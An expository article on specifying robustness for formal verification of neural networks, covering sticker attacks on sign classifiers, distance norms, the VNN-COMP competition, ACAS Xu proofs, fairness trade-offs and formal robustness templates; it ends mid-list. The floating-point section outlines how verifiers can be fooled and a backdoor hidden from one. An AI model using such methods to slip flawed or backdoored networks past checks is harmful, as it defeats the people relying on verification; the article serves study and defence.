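# Defining Robustness for AI Systems So That It Can Be Verified

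## What robustness means and what verification checks

Engineers call an AI system robust when it keeps behaving acceptably as its inputs or surroundings change. The term appears in research papers, technical standards and legislation, usually in a list of properties a trustworthy system should have. In formal verification, someone writes an exact statement of a property, called a specification, and a verifier tries to show by proof or exhaustive analysis that the system has that property. A growing body of research applies formal verification to the robustness of neural networks, but researchers have not agreed on an exact statement of robustness to verify.

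### A stop sign with stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built a classifier for American road signs. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Theirs had 17 labels, including Stop, Yield and Speed Limit 45. It was a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, come from training on labelled examples.

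Such a network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 30 pixels wide and 30 high is 2,700 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. The network turns that list into one confidence score per label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The scores usually add up to 1, like probabilities, but answers with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

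The classifier labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The researchers, who had full access to its parameters, ran an optimisation algorithm to find a pattern of black and white stickers that would make it label a stop sign as Speed Limit 45 from many distances and angles. They stuck the pattern on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled the sign Speed Limit 45 every time. From 40 feet, straight ahead, that label scored 0.68 and Stop scored 0.14. From 5 feet, at a 45-degree angle, the scores were closer, at 0.37 and 0.31. In video from a car driving towards the sign, the classifier gave the wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled the same sign without stickers correctly throughout.

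The stickered sign is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the system gets it wrong. (The stickers are plainly visible. "Slightly" here means that a human driver would take them for graffiti and still stop.)

It is unclear how far these results apply to cars. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand before classifying it. With a partly random crop, the classifier answered Speed Limit 45 about 70% of the time, although 90% of its answers were still wrong. Cars also contain more than a classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks, including a version of the sticker algorithm, on four commercial vehicle models. These attacks aimed to make the car miss a sign altogether. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and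 vehicle, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This may be partly because the commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has driven past it, so an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the approach. However, one of the successful attacks worked every time on the vehicle it affected.

### One word, several properties

In the older, software engineering sense of the word, a "robust" program copes with invalid input and with errors that arise while it runs. If a user types letters into a date field, the program should ask again instead of crashing. The stop sign example doesn't fit this definition, because the photograph is a valid input, a list of numbers of the right length and in the right range. The classifier doesn't crash, but it returns a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

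Robustness has several meanings within machine learning. In *A.I. Robustness*, a 2024 survey of around 370 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues found the notion "ill-defined" and sorted most of its uses into two branches. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing under deliberate attack, as with the stickers. Natural robustness is the ability to keep performing under unintended changes, such as the grain a camera adds in poor light. Failures can be just as odd without an attack, and the survey mentions a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

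*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) divides the natural branch further, into tolerance of noise and distortion, such as blur or pixelation from a damaged sensor, and tolerance of distribution shift. Distribution shift is a change in the overall pattern of which inputs occur and how often. A network that learned from clean pictures taken on sunny days may do badly in the rain even though each rainy picture is sharp. Tocchetti and colleagues don't make this distinction, since on their account noise also makes the test data differ in distribution from the training data. According to *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), an attacker can also induce a distribution shift, so such shifts don't belong only to the natural branch.

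Robustness is also linked to generalisation, which usually means doing well on new examples. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes the error on fresh data from the same distribution from the additional problems that arise when real-world data follow a different distribution from the laboratory's, and it ties robustness to both. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report that computer-vision papers have used "robustness" even for plain performance on a held-out test set, meaning examples kept back from training. They found a much narrower usage in work on text classifiers, where robustness is the largest "safe radius" around a given text within which word substitutions do not change the prediction.

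Tocchetti and colleagues' own general definition, which follows earlier work, is different. They define robustness as the insensitivity of a model's performance to "miscalculations of its parameters". That would cover a network that still works after an engineer rounds its parameters to fit them on a small chip. Taken literally, it would not cover the stop sign, the standard example of a robustness failure, because the stickers don't change the parameters.

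Tamponi and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that anyone who uses the word should specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable (robustness *of what*) and which changes the system has to withstand (robustness *to what*). For example, resistance to attack matters a great deal for a self-driving car, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may have no attacker to worry about.

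Robustness is distinct from accuracy, reliability, resilience and security, although usage varies. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a given set of inputs. The sign classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary images but failed on every photograph of the stickered sign. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, so rare inputs have little effect on it, however badly the system handles them. Resilience is how well a system limits the damage and recovers after something has gone wrong. Security covers everything an adversary might do, including stealing the model or corrupting its training data, and resistance to adversarial examples is one part of it.

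### The verification question

Verification starts from three things, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists as a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and the property in question, φ. The verifier has to answer yes or no: does S satisfy φ in E? Logicians write the claim as

E, S ⊨ φ

where the symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies". In many textbook cases E drops out. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that verifiers add it, especially for systems that react to their surroundings, in order to make their assumptions explicit. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system.

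The environment of conventional software is often well understood. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that has been mathematically checked against a formal specification, and notes that the correctness of such software is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine. The designer of a robot or a car knows its environment only partly, so whatever goes into E is a simplification, and a proof holds only to the extent that the simplification is accurate.

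The question about the stop sign can be posed in at least two ways. S could be the whole car, E the road with its traffic and weather, and φ "the car stops before the line". Or S could be the classifier alone, E a set of images, and φ "the answer is Stop". These two versions can have very different answers. In the commercial tests by Wang and colleagues, many attacks were defeated by the car's memory, which is not part of the classifier.

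Most verification of neural networks uses the second version. Ideally, E would be the set of all images of stop signs, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Researchers instead start from a single image with a known label and take E to be all the images close to it. The formal definitions built on this idea differ, but nearly all of them need a way to measure closeness.

### Distance between inputs

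Suppose an image has only two pixels, both grey, so that the input is a pair of numbers: (100, 100). A perturbation, meaning a change to the input, turns it into (103, 96). The first number has gone up by 3 and the second has gone down by 4. How far apart are the two images? A norm is a rule for turning such a list of changes into a single size, and three are in common use:

- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
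- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, by Pythagoras: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") takes the largest single change: 4.

The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs within some distance ε of it. With ε = 6, the perturbed image is inside the L2 neighbourhood, because its L2 distance from the original is 5. It is also inside the L∞ neighbourhood, but outside the L1 neighbourhood. In two dimensions, the L1 neighbourhood is a diamond, the L2 neighbourhood is a disc and the L∞ neighbourhood is a square. For the same ε, the square contains the disc, which contains the diamond. A claim of robustness "within distance 6" therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

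The differences are much larger on real images. If each of the 2,700 numbers in a small colour picture is raised by 1, the L∞ distance is 1, the L2 distance is about 52 and the L1 distance is 2,700. If only one number is raised, by 52, all three distances are 52. The two perturbations are about equally large in L2 distance, although the first is an invisible brightening and the second is a coloured speck. Tocchetti and colleagues also mention an L0 distance, which counts how many numbers have changed, regardless of the size of the change. It is 2,700 for the brightening and 1 for the speck.

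Much of the verification literature on images uses L∞. Typical radii are small, between 1/255 and 8/255 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, so no pixel value changes by more than eight of the 255 steps an ordinary image file allows.

### Proof, counterexample, timeout

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for verifiers. It defines an instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification has a precondition, which corresponds to E and defines the inputs to consider, and a postcondition on the output, which is φ. One set of 45 instances tests three networks on traffic signs, with three photographs per network and five L∞ radii around each photograph. Each instance has a time limit of up to 480 seconds.

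A *proof* means that no input in the neighbourhood breaks the property. It covers only one network, one photograph and one radius, and it depends on the tool being correct, which a user can rarely check. Verifiers have bugs. In the regular track of the competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they hope eventually to require tools to supply the proof itself. Rounding also adds doubt, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, which the computer running the network does not use.

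A *counterexample* is a specific input, inside the neighbourhood, on which the property fails. Anyone can check it by running the network on it, so it requires much less trust. Rounding can still change the result for cases very close to the boundary, and the organisers needed a special rule for them. One counterexample refutes the claim, but it doesn't show how many others there are or whether the system would ever encounter one in use.

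A *timeout* means the tool ran out of time before determining whether the property holds or fails. Some tools also return "unknown", typically because they use quick approximations that are too coarse to give an answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the competition's leading tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers, and on 14.33% of the checks for the hardest of the six.

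That tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This result does not show how much of deployed AI could be verified, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose the instances, and some of them shrink their networks to make verification feasible.

### Testing and validation

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and looks at the results. It can produce a counterexample, and several of the competing tools search for one before they attempt a proof. But testing cannot check every input in a neighbourhood. If each of an image's 2,700 numbers may move up or down by as many as eight steps, each can take 17 values, and the neighbourhood contains 17 to the power 2,700 images, a number with more than 3,300 digits. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists. One benchmark in the competition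 is designed to catch verifiers that claim a proof where none exists. It consists of synthetic problems, some with planted counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses "verification" for any methods that "yield high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. This standard is looser than proof and might admit very thorough testing.

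Validation means checking whether the specification captures what people need. (Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation" for checking a model on held-out data during development, which is a kind of testing.) No verifier can validate a specification, because it takes the specification as given. Suppose a tool proves that a classifier outputs Stop for every image within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of a particular photograph of a stop sign. A black sticker over a white letter changes the pixel values beneath it by most of the brightness scale, far more than 8/255, so the image with the sticker lies outside that neighbourhood. The classifier could therefore satisfy the specification in full and still classify the stickered sign as Speed Limit 45.

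## Why a property must be defined before it can be verified

A verifier's answer applies only to the property it checked, φ. If φ changes, the answer may no longer hold, even if the network and its environment stay the same. To get a useful answer, people therefore have to define φ first, and they can go wrong by omitting it, stating it ambiguously or stating the wrong property.

### Missing, ambiguous and wrong properties

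A verifier checks whether a system satisfies φ, so someone must define φ first. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program computed factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts. Turing could do this because mathematicians had already defined the factorial, so "the program is correct" had an exact meaning. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in a photograph or of a good translation from English to Hindi. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for such tasks because they cannot specify them. He concludes that it is unrealistic to prove a network fully correct, and that verifiers should aim for narrower properties that someone can state. Robustness is the most studied of these, partly because it is so generic that a researcher can require a network's answer to stay the same without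 defining what a cat is.

Two good tools can give different answers if the property φ is ambiguous. For example, a classifier simple enough to verify by hand takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, and outputs Yes if the score is positive and No otherwise. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1, so the output is Yes. Someone asks whether the classifier is "robust within 0.15" at this input, but doesn't name a norm.

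The answer depends on how far a perturbation of size 0.15 can lower the score. Under the L1 norm, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 0.15. The score falls most when the whole change is made to x₂, which has the larger weight, and the drop is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Under L2, the score falls fastest when the perturbation points directly against the weights (3, 4). It then falls by 5 for each unit of distance, because √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it drops by 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. Under L∞, both numbers can fall by the full 0.15, and the score drops by 7 × 0.15 = 1.05.

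| Norm | Fastest fall in score per unit of distance | Distance at which the score reaches 0 | Lowest score within 0.15 | Robust at 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 | Yes |
| L2 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.25 | Yes |
| L∞ | 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | −0.05 | No |

A tool that uses the L2 norm will return a proof, while one that uses L∞ will return a counterexample, the input (0.85, 0.85), where the score is −0.05. Both tools can be sound, meaning that they never return a proof of a false property. The counterexample is about 0.21 from (1, 1) in L2 distance, so it lies outside the neighbourhood that the L2 tool checked. The disagreement would remain even with better algorithms unless the property named the norm.

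A wrong φ is harder to notice, because the verifier's output looks normal. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that predicts house prices, where the predicted price should not go down if a house gets bigger. If r is the predicted price of the bigger house and r′ that of the smaller one, the property is r ≥ r′. Suppose someone mistypes this as r′ ≥ r′. Every network satisfies that property, because every number is at least as large as itself. The verifier will therefore return a valid proof even for a network that predicts lower prices for bigger houses.

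A specification can also be too strict. Suppose a company wants to replace an image classifier with a smaller, faster one and asks for a proof that the two always agree. Albarghouthi notes that such a proof will almost certainly fail, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and two networks are unlikely to agree on all of it. A noise image on which they disagree is a valid counterexample, but it gives the company no reason to keep the old classifier. He suggests a weaker property that requires the networks to agree only on images that differ slightly in brightness from those in a chosen set.

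### Aircraft collision avoidance: the specification came first

Engineers sometimes have most of φ before they have a network. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and gives one of five advisories: Clear of Conflict (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers first wrote it as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band. Each network scores all five advisories, and the system gives the one with the *lowest* score.

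Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties of these networks and built a tool, also called Reluplex, to check them. The tool writes the network as a list of equations, adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and searches for numbers that satisfy everything at once. Any such numbers are a counterexample. If the tool shows that none exist, the property holds.

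The problem is hard because each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit has two cases, so a tool that tried every combination could face 2³⁰⁰ separate problems. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets the units' outputs not match their inputs, repairs the units one by one, and tries both cases only for a unit it has already repaired several times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units this way was often enough to settle the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

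| Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for Clear of Conflict is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2. Same as 1 | Clear of Conflict is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not Clear of Conflict | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Not Clear of Conflict | 42 | 42 proofs |
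| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proof |
| 6. Intruder far away | Clear of Conflict | 1 | Proof |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of Conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proof |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of Conflict | 1 | Proof |

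The inputs here have physical meanings and units, and the lookup table is an independent standard for the right answer. When Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8, the researchers could compare it with the table and see that the network was wrong. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The formal properties are narrower than their descriptions. In property 5, "near and approaching from the left" means that the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left, and flying within 0.3 degrees of the exact opposite direction. The proof does not cover an intruder that approaches from the left at any other heading. Property 1 limits the score for Clear of Conflict, but does not require the network to choose that advisory. None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid a collision.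 Such a property would need a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether one network's advisory stays the same under small L∞ perturbations, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, it stayed the same at every radius tested. At another, it held at 0.025 but failed at 0.05. The lookup table contains no acceptable radius, so it can't be used to judge whether that is good enough. They conclude that people will have to set thresholds individually for different inputs. The case study therefore had a fairly good specification for collision advisories but almost none for robustness.

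### Fairness: several definitions that conflict

Fairness, by contrast, has many exact definitions. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes two families. Group fairness compares statistics across groups, for example by requiring a bank to approve the same share of applicants from each. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. The two can conflict, and so can different versions of group fairness.

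Suppose a tool flags defendants who it predicts will reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

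The tool satisfies φ if φ is "the error rates are the same in both groups", but not if φ is "a flag is equally reliable in both groups", because half of the flagged people in group B never reoffend. Cutting the false alarms in group B from 16 to 4 would fix this, since 16 of 20 flags would then be right. But the error rates would then differ, because only 5% of the non-reoffenders in group B would be flagged, compared with 20% in group A.

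This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Correct flags then make up a share p × t of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of non-reoffenders gives the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

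If t and v are the same in both groups but p is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless there are no false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan similarly proved that, for tools that output a risk score instead of a flag, three natural fairness conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. *Trustworthy AI* cites both results as evidence that reasonable notions of fairness can be incompatible.

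This conflict is harder to resolve than the one between norms. If the radius for the linear classifier is 0.14 instead of 0.15, the classifier is robust under all three norms, so a cautious buyer can ask for all three. But outside the exceptional cases, no flagging tool has both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, so someone other than the verifier has to choose which to require.

### Explainability and safety: no agreed definition

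*Trustworthy AI* calls a system explainable if a human can understand an explanation of its outcome "and/or" if the explanation is meaningful to the end user. Different people understand different things, but this definition doesn't specify which human must understand the explanation or how to test their understanding. The paper says that some desired properties, including transparency, have not yet been formalised and may never be.

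Researchers can still verify a substitute for explainability. Under one such definition, a set of input features explains an answer if the answer stays the same whenever those features are fixed, however the others change. For a stop sign, the explanation might be a patch of red pixels and part of the letter S. This property is exact, and a verifier can check it. But the definition does not mention a human, so several thousand scattered pixels could satisfy it without helping anyone understand the answer. A proof that the property holds is therefore a proof of explainability only for people who accept the definition.

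The term "safety" can have even less content. Dolcetti and colleagues call a model's predictions safe if they violate none of the specifications given beforehand, so every model would be safe if no specifications were given. The definition works for ACAS Xu, where someone had written specifications, but in general it leaves whoever writes the specifications to decide what safety means.

Some proposals for more capable AI rely heavily on this missing definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers build three things: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. These correspond closely to E, φ and the proof of E, S ⊨ φ. For a system that acts in the open world, however,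 both E and φ would have to cover far more than the movements of two aircraft.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees. Supporters can reply that the world model need not be exact, as long as it represents its own uncertainty, and that a narrow specification for a narrow task would be useful. This reply is strongest for systems like ACAS Xu and weaker for a general assistant, because a cautious model of everything the assistant might affect could make it impossible to prove anything.

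Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, make a similar distinction between the components of a single car. They suspect that some vision algorithms are "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety, but think that researchers can formulate useful properties for other components, such as the route planner. A planner's inputs are positions and speeds, so its specification can resemble the one for ACAS Xu, whereas a vision system's specification would need to define what a pedestrian is.

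### The system needs an exact definition too

Verification needs an exact definition of the system S as well as the property φ. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. In single precision, a common format with about seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same trained parameters can give slightly different networks on different machines.

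Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to return either a proof or a counterexample. They used image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened an ordinary image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the classifier was robust around it. A reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have tipped the answer the other way.
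2. They searched the image's neighbourhood for the point where the classifier came closest to changing its answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that point, without leaving the neighbourhood, until rounding errors pushed the real program over the boundary.

Jia and Rinard constructed counterexamples to properties supposedly proved with MIPVerify, for each of five ways of running the classifiers, on CPUs and GPUs. They note that the usual formula for robustness does not specify the network exactly until someone chooses an implementation.

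Other attacks change the network itself. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor, a built-in way to trigger wrong answers, from the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. Some of these tools account for rounding in their own calculations, but that guarantees correct bounds only on the ideal, real-number output, not on what the deployed program computes.

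How much this matters depends on who supplies the network. Jia and Rinard's images sit at the edge of what the verifier can prove, and a network that passes with a wide margin is unlikely to fail because of rounding in the seventh digit. But the problem is serious for a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, because the stranger can design the network to exploit rounding errors that the verifier misses.

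The remedies for floating-point error have drawbacks. Reluplex periodically measures its accumulated rounding error and restarts part of the calculation if it gets too large, although Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. A verifier can model the arithmetic bit by bit, but Albarghouthi says that this usually takes more computation than reasoning about real numbers, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed program are significantly harder to compute. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point error by using a small set of exact values. Work continues on the gap between real-number proofs and floating-point execution, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Until someone closes that gap, a careful claim should specify the software, hardware and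 number format along with the parameters.

### Can verification produce the definition?

One could object that this order is backwards. People rarely know exactly what they want before they start, and often discover it by trying to verify something and seeing what goes wrong.

The ACAS Xu case supports the objection. Property 2 required, reasonably it seemed, that Clear of Conflict never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, so the counterexamples had exposed a fault in the specification. *Trustworthy AI* describes this as a normal part of verification, in which people may need to modify the environment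 model, the property or the system. It suggests starting with a specification small enough to check by hand and then refining it.

Benchmarks also support the objection. Machine-learning researchers often specify correct behaviour only through a set of labelled examples, and they have made a great deal of progress that way. A verification benchmark likewise lets people compare tools without agreeing on what "robust" means. But each instance has an exact specification. A tool that solves the traffic-sign instances in the VNN-COMP competition has verified the network in particular neighbourhoods around particular photographs. Nobody had to define "a robust sign recogniser" for that, and the result doesn't establish that the network is one.

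There is also a risk that a benchmark becomes the default definition of robustness because tools can check its properties. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that robustness at individual inputs is not evidence that an autonomous vehicle as a whole is robust. They want researchers to write new safety specifications for machine learning and then develop tools to check them.

The objection shows that people can start verifying before they have a final definition and revise it between verdicts, but the verifier still needs a fixed definition for each run. Reluplex had a fixed φ each time it ran, and its counterexamples to property 2 were informative only because that property was exact enough for a network to violate.

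If a team weakens φ after every failure, it will eventually reach a property that the network satisfies, and the last proof will look the same as if the team had chosen that property at the start. The counterexample to property 2 led to a change of mind about the specification, which required someone to judge what behaviour was acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 led instead to a plan to retrain the network, because the lookup table settled which behaviour was correct. Reluplex could not have made either decision. A team that revises φ should therefore record the old version, the counterexample and the reason for the change.

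Some verification results still hold when the property changes. A proof also covers any property that demands less. For example, the proof that the linear classifier is robust within 0.15 under L2 also covers L1 at the same radius, because the L1 neighbourhood lies inside the L2 one. A counterexample also refutes any property that demands more. If the new property is stronger than one already proved, as in the move from L2 to L∞, the old proof is not enough and someone has to run the verifier again.

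## Formal definitions of robustness at a single input

Local definitions of robustness limit what a network may do near one input. They differ in which inputs count as near and what counts as a failure, so the same network can satisfy one definition and violate another for the same photograph.

### Robustness as the absence of an attack

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a template general enough to cover most of them. In the claim E, S ⊨ φ, they take the attacker to be E, the network to be S and robustness to be φ. The template describes a failure, and robustness is the absence of one. Given a network f and an input x, the attacker looks for another input x′ that meets three constraints:

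1. *Admissibility:* x′ belongs to a set of allowed inputs.
2. *Distance:* x′ is close enough to x. A function μ measures how far apart they are, and a parameter α sets the limit, usually as μ(x, x′) ≤ α.
3. *Target behaviour:* the network behaves differently on x′ in the way the attacker wants, by at least some amount β.

If such an x′ exists, the network is not robust at x. To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that no input meets all three constraints.

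The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 shows why admissibility is separate from distance. With L∞ distance and α = 0.15, it fails at (1, 1) because the score is negative at (0.85, 0.85). Suppose the two inputs come from a sensor that never reads below 0.9. If only possible readings are admissible, (0.85, 0.85) is excluded. The lowest score the attacker can reach is then 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9 − 6 = 0.3, so the classifier is robust at (1, 1) for the same α.

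In the 2013 paper that made adversarial examples famous, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label. In the template, the admissible inputs are images with every pixel between 0 and 1, μ is L2 distance, and the target behaviour is that f(x′) equals the chosen label. The attacker minimizes α. This version doesn't need β, because there are no degrees of matching a label.

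To train networks that resist attack, Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) looked for parameters that minimise the highest loss within a set of allowed perturbations, such as an L∞ neighbourhood, averaged over the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Finding the highest loss for a single training example is an attack in which the perturbation must lie in the allowed set, the loss must reach β, and the attacker makes β as large as possible. Dreossi and colleagues put no limit on admissible inputs here, so a perturbed pixel could be brighter than white. Their template doesn't cover the average over the data or the choice of parameters, because these involve many inputs and many networks.

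Szegedy's version describes a targeted attack, so a proof that no such attack exists rules out only one wrong label. Even if a verifier proves that no small perturbation changes the label from Stop to Speed Limit 45, one may still change it to Yield. A broader guarantee must rule out any change of label, so the target behaviour becomes f(x′) ≠ f(x). Dreossi and colleagues note that these untargeted examples are easier to find and harder to prevent.

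The template can also describe attacks that have to work under varying conditions, like the stickers that fooled a classifier from many distances and angles. Anish Athalye and colleagues, for example, average both the attacker's success and the distance between the original and altered images over random image transformations.

Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that the template is local, so it doesn't cover how a network behaves across a whole population of inputs. They also acknowledge that it leaves out data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data. Poisoning changes f itself, and the template takes f as given.

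### A wider relation

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition for any part of a machine-learning system. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, and the *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the range of changes to consider, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

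d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the difference between two states of the target, α is the tolerance, and "do(M) = m" means setting M to m. The definition requires only that the target would stay within the tolerance if someone made this change, so nobody has to actually make it.

The target and the modifier answer Tamponi and colleagues' questions, robustness *of what* and *to what*. The domain and the tolerance turn the answers into a claim that could be false. Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect COVID-19 in X-ray images. The target is the network's accuracy, which is 90% on the hospital's own scanner, and the modifier is the scanner. The hospital chooses five scanner models as the domain and three percentage points as the tolerance. If accuracy on one of the five falls to 86%, the network isn't robust, even if hardly anyone uses that scanner. Freiesleben and Grote contrast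 robustness with measures of uncertainty, which give less weight to unlikely cases.

They don't think anyone can fix the domain or the tolerance once and for all. Some change in conditions will always make a network perform worse, so a universal domain makes little sense. The right tolerance depends on the application. A system that helps doctors reach a diagnosis needs a much lower tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

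| Decision | Dreossi and colleagues | Freiesleben and Grote |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Always the input | The modifier |
| Which changes count? | The admissible set, the distance μ and its limit α | The domain |
| What should stay stable? | The network's behaviour on one input | The target |
| How much change is a failure? | The target behaviour and β | The distance d and the tolerance |

The wider relation can cover data poisoning, with the training data as the modifier, and the explanations that some tools give for a network's answers. But it is less useful for writing a specification. Dreossi's template at least requires a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both of which a verifier needs, whereas a "domain" could be almost anything.

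Neither template implies that robustness is good. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's answer. Some of these maps barely change when researchers alter the network, and this robustness is a reason to doubt that they explain the network.

### Four definitions of acceptable behaviour

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four local definitions. Each one sets a condition for every input x′ within distance ε of x. In the formulas below, f(x) is the list of scores the network gives x, single bars denote the distance between inputs, and double bars denote the distance between lists of scores.

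- Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ): the scores move by at most δ. ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ
- Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L): the scores move by at most L times as much as the input does. ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × |x′ − x|
- Classification robustness, CR(ε): the true label y keeps the highest score. argmax f(x′) = y
- Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η): the true label's score stays above η. f(x′)ᵧ > η

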